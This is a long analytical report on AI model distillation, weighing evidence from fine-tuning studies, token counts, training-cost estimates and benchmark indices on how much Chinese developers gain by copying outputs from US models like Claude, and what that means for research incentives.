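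Two years later, Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on training data for reasoning. For their final model, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were in maths, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, generated the reasoning in these examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning, raised the trained model's average score across 12 tests from 24.0% to 55.3%.

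| Study | Training data | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, 13-billion-weight student | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Natural Questions (facts) | 20% | 15% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, 13-billion-weight student | 6,000 similar questions | Natural Questions (facts) | 20% | 27% |
| Guha and colleagues, 7-billion-weight student | 1.2 million reasoning examples | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
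| Guha and colleagues, 7-billion-weight student | 1.2 million reasoning examples | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| Guha and colleagues, 7-billion-weight student | 1.2 million reasoning examples | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Guha and colleagues, 7-billion-weight student | 1.2 million reasoning examples | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7% | 10.2% |

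The studies differ in several ways that might explain the results. The 2023 student models learned from ordinary chat answers, while the 2025 student learned from long worked solutions. The 2025 student also started from Qwen2.5, a far stronger base than the LLaMA models of early 2023, and its tests were closer to its training data. Neither study separates the effects of these factors.

Still, the most likely explanation is that reasoning is easier to copy than knowledge. A technique for solving equations works on thousands of problems, so worked examples can teach it. A single fact helps with far fewer questions. One sample question in the 2023 study is who plays the medical examiner in *Hawaii Five-0*, and knowing the answer doesn't help with the next question. This would explain why training on broad ChatGPT data, about a thousandth of the amount used in pre-training, did not improve factual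 knowledge. The 6,000 targeted questions can't have contained most of the test's answers either. They probably taught the student model to recall facts it had already learned, which is how Gudibande and colleagues interpret fine-tuning in general.

The last row of the table fits this explanation. Humanity's Last Exam covers specialist knowledge from many fields, and training on 1.2 million examples of reasoning in maths, code and science did not improve the student's score. The result is only suggestive, though, because models this small did badly on the exam however they were trained.

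In "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies could protect a lead by pre-training better models. But they wrote that a developer with an equally good pre-trained model could easily mimic a competitor's style and behaviour. Some Chinese developers now pre-train very large models of their own, so the study is less reassuring for US companies than its title suggests.

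### Epoch AI's measurements

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses four of them, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to estimate how much distillation can achieve.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
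| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights in total but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the largest student is much smaller than the second column suggests. It still kept most of its teacher's score on all three tests. The smallest student's results depended heavily on the test. It kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

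The estimated savings vary just as widely. To reach a given GPQA score, the students needed several times less pre-training computation than models that had not learned from R1. For MATH, they needed at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference and looks for broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so six-fold is at best an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI distilled GPT-5-mini from the larger GPT-5. People who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does quite a bit worse on some other tests.

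From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can give a developer the benefit of several times more computing power across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times more. Ten times is roughly the computing advantage it thinks the leading US companies have over many Chinese and open-model developers. It also warns that distilled models may do better on well-known benchmarks than in general use.

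Even the table of R1's students needs some caution. Guha and colleagues tested the distilled 7-billion-weight model and got 33.2% on GPQA, against 49.1% in Epoch AI's table, presumably because the tests were run differently. Accounts of the training also differ. Epoch AI writes that the students learned from R1's probabilities for every possible token, which an API customer can't normally see. Guha and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on written questions, reasoning and answers. Their description fits better with the 800,000 written examples that Epoch AI counts, and if it is correct, the results are relevant to distillation through an API.

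These student models also had the advantage of being trained by R1's own developer. DeepSeek could generate as much of R1's reasoning as it liked, check it and discard the failures. A company that collects Claude's reasoning through false accounts has to get around the provider's defences and may not receive a complete trace.

### Does reinforcement learning make copying more or less important?

Reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of a leading model's training than it did in 2023. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argued that this shift had made copying more valuable. He says Chinese developers can improve quickly and cheaply by using frontier models as teachers instead of building training environments from scratch. He gives no measurements, and his main example is Thinking Machines, which used Chinese models to get past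 the cold-start problem, in which a model fails at nearly everything and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

Lambert replied that Thompson had the trend backwards. He argues that copied reasoning is most useful for fine-tuning before the main reinforcement learning begins, and that this early stage now contributes a smaller share of final performance. Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, agrees that copied data mostly provides a starting point and that "the real capabilities leaps" come later. On this reading, the Thinking Machines example supports Lambert because the help came at the start.

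A small amount of copied data might have a large effect by giving a student model a good start, even if it accounts for very little of the training. Suppose the student makes 64 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the student will solve fewer than 1 problem in 100 at least once. At 1% it will solve nearly half of them, and at 10% almost all. Copied examples that raise the success rate from 0.01% to 10% would therefore turn a useless set of problems into a useful one, and reinforcement learning could then produce most of the remaining improvement.

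Whether it does depends on how hard it would be to get those first successes some other way. Millidge thinks it isn't very hard, because a developer can run its own model many times, keep the rare successes and train on them, which wastes some computing power but works. He writes that the usual obstacles are building varied training environments that the model can't cheat and dealing with unreliable graders. Addxorrol's account of the compute-intensive search implies larger savings, at least for problems that the student almost never solves.

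The best evidence for Millidge's side comes from models that learned to reason without a competitor's traces. DeepSeek produced R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. R1-Zero was somewhat unstable and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of examples, some of them cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, before it trained R1. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1 did not learn by copying examples from other models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. OpenAI and the US agencies dispute this.

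A cleaner example comes from Microsoft, which has no obvious reason to hide copying from US models. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models", and the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Microsoft describes it as competitive with others of similar size, which is a lower standard than matching the frontier. Millidge also doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its training data, since the internet is now full of them. Even so, MAI-Thinking-1 makes it hard to argue that a well-funded developer needs a competitor's outputs to build a strong reasoning model, though it doesn't show how much sooner Microsoft might have finished by using them.

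CNAS makes a stronger case than Thompson that copying helps throughout training, arguing that the gains compound. A better fine-tuned model can solve more reinforcement learning problems, so it can learn from harder ones. The developer can then add its improved answers to the next model's pre-training data, so that model starts from a higher level. If copied data improves one of these steps, the others benefit too.

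CNAS's evidence for the size of the effect is indirect. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such elaborate campaigns unless the campaigns helped them. It also cites a Fudan University researcher, Wang Xiang, who wrote that Chinese companies must break free from their "reliance on shortcuts", and it points to the weakness of China's industry for expert-written data and training environments. The campaigns do show that the companies expect a benefit, but a small one might be enough to motivate them, as *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues in Moonshot's case. The same article judges that copying from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but doesn't come close to explaining all of its ability. The argument about China's data industry may also be becoming outdated. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from that July, Lambert and Brand said they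 were starting to hear of new Chinese companies in this business.

The sharpest disagreement is over grading. Lambert says a large reinforcement learning run involves millions of attempts, and he recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million for Thinking Machines. Having a top US model grade each one would be very expensive and slow the training, and he thinks a developer's own grader might do the job as well. He dismissed DeepSeek's use of Claude for grading as a small experiment or a way to start off an internal model.

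Anthropic's September figures weaken that argument because they are far higher than the February count for DeepSeek. At Alibaba's volume, a Chinese developer could conceivably have Claude grade a whole run. But the totals include other uses, so they don't show that any developer did this.

Lambert's own suggestion about an internal model is also relevant. A developer could have Claude grade a few hundred thousand answers, train a cheaper grader on the results, and use that grader for the millions of attempts in reinforcement learning. Claude would then influence the reinforcement learning indirectly. This avoids the practical objections to using a frontier model to grade every attempt.

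### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

Guha and colleagues found that a weaker model can be a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet students that learned from QwQ scored higher on average than those that learned from R1, by 1.9 points with coding questions and 2.6 with maths questions. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced much worse students than either.

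Researchers have since tried to replace QwQ with newer and stronger teachers. According to Lambert and Brand, many attempts have failed, and nobody knows why. Lambert says he isn't sure that training his institute's Olmo model on the reasoning of Claude or Gemini would make Olmo smarter, even if he had free access to that reasoning. According to Interconnects, outputs from some teachers have unexpectedly made students worse.

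The claim that Chinese developers depend on the latest US models is weaker if an older open-weight model can teach nearly as well, because a developer may then have no need to query Claude. But most of the evidence comes from small student models. Many of these are Qwen models, as is the teacher QwQ, and that similarity may have made its outputs easier to learn from. A Chinese developer with a model hundreds of times larger and staff who have spent years on the problem may well have worked out how to learn from stronger teachers, as Lambert suspects.

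Lambert also thinks the latest US models are most useful when a developer is entering an unfamiliar field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which US companies are far ahead. A few good solutions from a frontier model could serve as the first examples for fine-tuning, and he estimates this might save a few months in one such field. He thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have been useful for training K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

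A student model can also surpass its teacher. Imitation alone roughly limits a student to what its teacher can do, according to Gudibande and colleagues, but reinforcement learning afterwards can take it past that limit. Lambert points out in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time better than its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to distillation from Opus inside the company. So a Chinese developer may have copied Claude even if its model beats Claude on some test.

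Each side has an interest in the answer. Lambert and Millidge build models with the help of synthetic data and would suffer from broad restrictions, but they also know the work first-hand. CNAS wants the US government to act against Chinese distillation. Thompson's interest is less clear, because he believes that copying helps a great deal but still wants the law to stop US providers from forbidding it. Lambert and Millidge have the better evidence on how copying works: copied data mainly helps to start a process in which the student model produces most of the improvement itself. Their conclusion that copying has little effect on the finished model is less secure, because nobody has shown how long that process would take without copied data.

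### What 400 billion tokens can and cannot tell us

Lambert estimated that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude by multiplying the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report by an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. CNAS wrote that even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI had estimated at 6.4 billion tokens.

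That overstates the difference. An equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data. The companies' shares were also very far from equal:

| Developer | Exchanges (February report) | Tokens at Lambert's rates | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
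| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |

On these figures, DeepSeek took less from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1, but both figures depend on guesses. The 6.4 billion tokens come from assuming 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each. Epoch AI's later article assumes 5,000 tokens each, which gives 4 billion tokens.

The figures show that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough text from Claude to help train a model, and Lambert wrote that this quantity could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. His team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times as much a reasonable amount.

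We can't tell from these token counts how much any model improved. R1's 6.4 billion fine-tuning tokens were a finished selection, whereas the tokens from Claude were raw traffic, some of which the companies must have discarded. An exchange that grades an answer or cleans a document may also add very little text to a training set. And DeepSeek's own models wrote most of R1's fine-tuning data, after reinforcement learning had taught them to reason. Fine-tuning was a small part of R1's training by volume. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, and the 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude would be 1% to 3% of that.

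The September counts would give far larger totals. At the same rates of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, comparable with what R1 generated during its main run of reinforcement learning. But those rates may not apply, since nobody has published the average length of the exchanges. The US agencies, which had access to more than Anthropic's public reports and covered several providers, mentioned only "billions" of tokens.

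### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this dispute. A developer would make two copies of a pre-trained model and give them the same post-training, except that only the first would train on data copied from another model's outputs. Both would get the same total computing power, so the second could use the computation the first saved for its own search. The developer would test both after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. If the second caught up by the end, Lambert and Millidge would be right that copying mainly provides a head start. If the gap lasted or widened, that would support CNAS's view that the gains compound.

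Outsiders can't run this experiment on a leading Chinese model. CNAS explains that they would need the developer's pre-trained model, its private training data and the answers it collected, and they have none of these in full. The answers are scattered across the records of several US companies. Even if outsiders had all three, CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A fair comparison would also need a model that had never learned from another model's outputs, which is difficult to produce because those outputs now make up so much of the internet.

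The Chinese developers could run the experiment and may already have done so on a small scale. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, doubts they will publish the results, because a paper would have to reveal how they got the reasoning out of US models.

Academics could try a cheaper version with an open-weight teacher and a student of modest size. This would at least show whether the benefits of copied data persist after a long run of reinforcement learning, which the OpenThoughts experiments did not include. The result might not apply to a model with trillions of weights or to the next generation of tasks. CNAS notes that using a US model to grade problems probably has a very different effect when the problems take 10,000 tokens to solve than when they take 10 million.

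## How much money and time does copying save?

Copying spares a developer part of its research and much of the work of making training data. The developer still has to train its own model and run it for customers, and both take a lot of computing power. For a model like Kimi K3, the saving is roughly tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than the billions US developers have spent on research. The time saved is harder to estimate but is probably months.

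### Where the money goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that paid for final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

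Developers also pay for staff and for inference (running finished models for customers). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

| Cost | Size at a leading developer | Effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and failed experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Falls, but any follower saves some of this without distilling |
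| Training data | Partly included in the line above, plus payments to experts and suppliers | Falls most |
| Final training run | About 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | Pre-training costs almost the same; post-training may get shorter |
| Running the product | $2.7 billion at Anthropic in 2025 | None |

The saving is clearest for data. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. Once an American model has answered a hard question, the Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes. Otherwise, the team would have to pay an expert to write the solution or use computing power to search for it.

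It is less clear how much copying saves on research, because followers save on research even when they copy nobody's outputs. They read papers, hire people who know the methods and see from a competitor's product which ideas work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released limited information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training computation. Even a perfectly enforced ban on distillation would leave these savings in place.

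If followers could skip most experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu tested this on two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is consistent with copying, but much of it comes from Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share drops to about 12%. That figure is a little too low because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. MiniMax's accounts also stop in September 2025, months before Anthropic reported the company's campaign against Claude. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right, though both companies still spent most of their research computing on something other than final runs.

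Distillation does not remove the cost of inference, but Chinese models are still much cheaper to use. In July 2026, Moonshot's K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50. This difference is not a measure of the research Moonshot avoided, because it has other causes. Those Gordon lists include cheaper electricity, cheaper local chips and a willingness to give up profit for market share. Other companies can also host an open-weight model without having to recover any research costs.

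### What the tokens cost, and what they replace

The most striking version of the commercial argument compares the price of a model's answers with the price of inventing it. At Fable 5's price, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the campaigns in Anthropic's February report would cost:

150,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $7.5 million  
400,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $20 million

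OpenAI and Anthropic have spent 900 to 2,400 times as much on research computing since 2024, based on the $18 billion figure that IAPS takes from Epoch AI's data.

The $18 billion is plausible for spending through the end of 2025. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 and Anthropic's $4.1 billion in 2025 make up about half of it, and the remainder would have to come from OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so the 2025 budget was large enough to cover the remainder.

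The total is now well out of date. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly another $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both figures include inference. If research took only a third of this spending, Anthropic alone has added about $6 billion to the total.

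The comparison is still a poor guide to what copying saves. The token bill is too high because it uses the price of Fable 5, which came out in June, after the campaigns in the February report. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Claude model at the time, cost less, at $25 per million output tokens. Few distillers pay list price anyway. Some resellers offer discounts of 70% to 90%, which would cut the bill to between $750,000 and $6 million even at Fable's rate. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. However, the bill leaves out what distillers pay for their own prompts, which providers charge for separately.

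The larger problem is that the ratio compares the costs of different things. The $18 billion covered two years of research at two companies, including every model they released and many they didn't. The money spent on tokens bought a set of examples, which are useless without a model to train on them.

A fairer comparison would set one company's tokens against that company's own training run. Moonshot has not published K3's training cost, but a rough estimate is possible from an earlier model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with the formula

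cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These estimates are based on a chip that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, runs at 15% to 35% of that speed in most training, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, K2 Thinking's final training run cost $5 million to $24 million. K2 Thinking has about 1 trillion weights, and K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, K3's final run cost $14 million to $66 million. That range is probably too low, since developers tend to train newer models on more text and with more reinforcement learning.

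Moonshot's share of the February tokens was 34 to 85 billion, which would cost $1.7 million to $4.3 million at Fable's price. So the copied data would have cost little compared with the final run, and even less compared with Moonshot's research as a whole. If final runs take the same share of research computing spending at Moonshot as at MiniMax or Z.ai, Moonshot's total research computing costs four to eight times as much as its final runs.

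Epoch AI tentatively suggests that distillation can be worth several times more computing power. If the multiple is three, Moonshot would have needed a run three times as large to reach the same level without distillation, at an extra cost of $28 million to $132 million. The saving would be several times greater if its experiments also had to grow in proportion. Lambert thinks copied data adds little once reinforcement learning is done, which would make three too high and the saving much smaller. In any of these cases, a few million dollars of tokens looks like an excellent purchase, which helps explain why developers go to such trouble to get them.

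*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger multiple, with a distilled model of 8 billion weights taking over 2,000 times less computation to create than an ordinary one. It puts the training of Qwen3-8B at about 1.26 million chip-hours and the distillation at 622. But the distilled model is Qwen3-8B itself, trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so in total it took slightly more computation than the ordinary one.

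The 622 hours are still informative about developers that, unlike Moonshot and DeepSeek, don't pre-train their own models. A small company can download a free base model, train it on a teacher model's reasoning and spend very little. But it avoids the cost of pre-training because Alibaba released its base model for free, and restricting access to Claude or GPT wouldn't change that.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

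The best-known claim about cheap AI comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024. DeepSeek estimated that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or about $10,000 worth.

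DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments" (which remove one part of a system to see whether it matters). It also left out salaries. If V3's final run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of the research computing behind it, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, that computing cost $25 million to $58 million. This is only a guide, because Denain and Wu's percentages cover all of a company's models over about a year.

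US agencies object to the $5.6 million figure for a different reason. In their September advisory, they called it "misleading" because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably minor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of late 2024, cost $15 per million output tokens, so ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000 and raised DeepSeek's figure by less than 3%. DeepSeek would have needed about 370 billion tokens to double the figure, and the agencies mention only "billions" for six companies together.

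The advisory's muddled dates matter here too. The figure is for the first version of V3, so it can't be missing the cost of data from teacher models that came out after that training run finished.

The agencies may instead mean what US companies spent to create the models that produced the data. That cost is real, but it would not belong in DeepSeek's accounts, just as the cost of Google's research does not belong in the accounts of everyone who learned from its papers. The $5.6 million figure is misleading mainly when people compare it with a US company's whole budget. The comparable US figure is the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, which covered several models.

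### Imitation in other industries

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They counted every cost of bringing an imitation to market, from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, an imitator spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long.

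The cost ratio varied widely around the average, and in about half the cases it was either below 40% or above 90%. In roughly one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, generally because the innovator had specialised know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years.

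If distillation is worth three times the computing power, the copier's cost ratio is about 33% for the work that distillation helps with, which would put AI near the low end of the 1981 sample. The ratio for the whole business must be higher, because the copier also pays for staff and inference. Anthropic's phrase "fraction of the cost" would be accurate whether the ratio was 1% or 65%.

A language model is easier to copy than a drug or a machine in one respect. Its reasoning trace is a worked demonstration of how to solve a problem, whereas buying a rival's machine doesn't reveal how its engineers think. But the trace doesn't show how the developer trained the model to reason that way, so Chinese developers still have to work this out or learn it through other channels.

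### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of lead time depend heavily on what one measures. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The data appear to end in December 2025.

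Scaling01 applied the same index to Kimi K3 in July 2026 and compared it with the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. K3 was then both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model, so the results are also estimates of how far open-weight models trail.

| Estimate | Index | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| scaling01, K3 against the nearest US models | Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
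| scaling01, Chinese and US trend lines | Epoch AI | 6.1 months |
| scaling01, K3 against the nearest US models | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Chinese and US trend lines | Artificial Analysis | 2.9 months |

The two indexes disagree because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis score, and K3 is very good at those but worse at other tasks. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Axios reported that British and American government testers found K3's hacking skills significantly below those of other frontier models.

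All these figures measure how long ago a US model had the ability that K3 has now. Projecting when Chinese models will catch up with a leading US model gives a longer lag. Scaling01 projected that they would match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected users in April 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February, so a lag counted from release dates also leaves out the time US companies spend testing models or holding them back. Chinese developers now have more recent US models to match as well. In November Epoch AI named Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the leaders on its index.

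### How much of the catching up is copying?

Epoch AI's index provides only thin evidence that the gap has closed. K3's lag is shorter than the average since 2023 but within the range of earlier Chinese models' lags. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gap probably hadn't changed much, and quoted Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that it might be widening. Scaling01's trend lines also suggest that it is widening. Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year even without counting Mythos Preview, compared with about 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot.

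The rapid catching up shows mostly on the Artificial Analysis index. That index mostly measures coding and the use of software tools, which are also the skills Chinese developers tried hardest to extract from Claude. This is consistent with copying having narrowed the gap, but equally consistent with developers training for the skills that customers pay for and benchmarks test, which they would do even without a model to copy.

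A US official told Reuters that the narrowing was mainly due to distillation, and people close to Chinese developers disagreed, but Reuters reported no figures to support either side. The number of exchanges each developer had with Claude provides a modest check on both claims. In the February report, MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet scaling01 lists DeepSeek but not MiniMax among the leading Chinese developers. Moonshot had over 20 times as many as DeepSeek, but their best models from late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 145.1 and 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error.

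So the amount copied from Claude does not predict which developer does best. DeepSeek may have copied more from OpenAI, which has accused it of copying, or bought transcripts that no provider could trace to it. A small, well-chosen set of answers may also help a developer more than a large one. These possibilities make the comparison weaker evidence but do not reverse its result.

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power saved gives a rough upper limit on the time saved. Epoch AI reports that spending on computing grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so these companies take about 10 to 12 months to triple it. If distillation is worth three times the computing power, it could move a follower forward by about that much. The real gain should be smaller, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the leaders' effective computing power triples sooner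 than their spending does. Lambert's guess of a few months in one unfamiliar field is at the low end. Even a gain of three or four months would matter when the whole lag is about five.

The next Chinese models may provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early signs that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If copying from Claude was a main source of Chinese progress, the next Chinese models should fall further behind US ones, particularly in coding and tool use. The test won't be clean, because developers can still train on answers they have saved or turn to other US models, and the tighter chip restrictions Washington announced in November could widen the gap by themselves. But if the gap stays the same despite the new defences and the chip restrictions,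 it will be hard to argue that copying was the main reason it was small.

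## Does copying weaken the incentive to pay for frontier research?

Copying can weaken the incentive to pay for research, but nobody has shown that it has already done so in AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, even though Chinese developers were copying from Claude on a large scale. The risk is greater in the longer run, because Anthropic has committed to spending it can recover only if many more customers pay for its models.

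### Arrow's argument

The commercial argument goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention". Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse. A steelmaker that discovers a better process can use it in one mill or a hundred, and so can its competitors once they learn how it works. Competition then drives down the price of steel, and the discoverer may never earn back what it spent on research. A company that expects this will do less research than would be best for society, and perhaps none.

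Arrow did not think ownership rights could solve the problem completely. Once a discovery exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on, but at that price the discoverer earns nothing. A patent lets the discoverer earn a return by excluding others or charging them, so fewer people use the discovery. Similarly, a rule against distillation may encourage new models, but it limits the use of what existing models have made possible.

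Arrow also pointed out that knowledge is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Selling access through an API largely avoids this problem, since customers pay for answers while the developer keeps the weights and methods secret. Distillation brings part of the problem back, because a large enough collection of answers contains some of the knowledge the developer meant to keep secret.

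*Market Design for AI* (2026) gives a simple mathematical version of Arrow's argument, though here AI companies do the taking. In the model, an AI company trains on the work of writers and other creators. If the company pays nothing for that work, each creator's best response is to make no effort. The paper adds that the company might still choose to pay in advance to make sure creators keep producing.

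The result is this stark because the creators in the model have no other reward for their effort. But a frontier developer has paying customers, and competitors need time to copy its models. Whether its research is profitable therefore depends on how much it earns before and after competitors catch up.

### When does research pay?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend an amount C on research for a new model that it expects to sell for T months. For the first L months, its lead time, no competitor can match the model, and it makes a profit of a each month. Competition then reduces the monthly profit to b. (Profit here means revenue minus the cost of running the model, before any research costs.) The investment pays if

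a × L + b × (T − L) > C

To see how this works, take some invented numbers. The research costs $10 billion and the model sells for 24 months, earning $1 billion a month while it is ahead and $0.2 billion a month afterwards. In billions of dollars, the condition becomes:

1 × L + 0.2 × (24 − L) > 10  
4.8 + 0.8 × L > 10  
L > 6.5

The developer needs a lead of more than six and a half months.

| Lead time | Profit during the lead | Profit afterwards | Total | After the $10 billion research cost |
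|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $12 billion | $2.4 billion | $14.4 billion | gain of $4.4 billion |
| 7 months | $7 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.4 billion | gain of $0.4 billion |
| 4 months | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | loss of $2 billion |

Each month of lead is worth $0.8 billion to this developer. If copying cut its lead from 12 months to 7, it would lose $4 billion but would still do the research. A cut from 7 months to 4 would cost it only $2.4 billion but would make the research unprofitable. The effect on research therefore depends more on how close the project was to breaking even than on the size of the developer's loss.

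The case against copying should count only the lead time lost because of copying. Chinese developers would probably catch up within a year or so even without distillation, so a perfectly enforced ban might give the developer a few extra months, but not the full 24 months.

The lead needed in this example also depends heavily on how much the developer earns after competitors catch up. If it made $0.4 billion a month instead of $0.2 billion, a lead of about three weeks would be enough. If it made nothing, it would need ten months. Copying therefore does much less harm to a developer that can keep its customers after losing its technical lead.

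Research can fail, and money that arrives later is worth less, so a developer would want a longer lead than the formula gives. The developer can also choose a smaller project instead of cancelling. Frontier models now become outdated much sooner than in the example. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.2 by November. A shorter product life leaves less time to recover the cost of each model, although much of the research carries over to the next one. It also means a copy may arrive after the developer has replaced the original with a better model.

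### How innovators protect their returns

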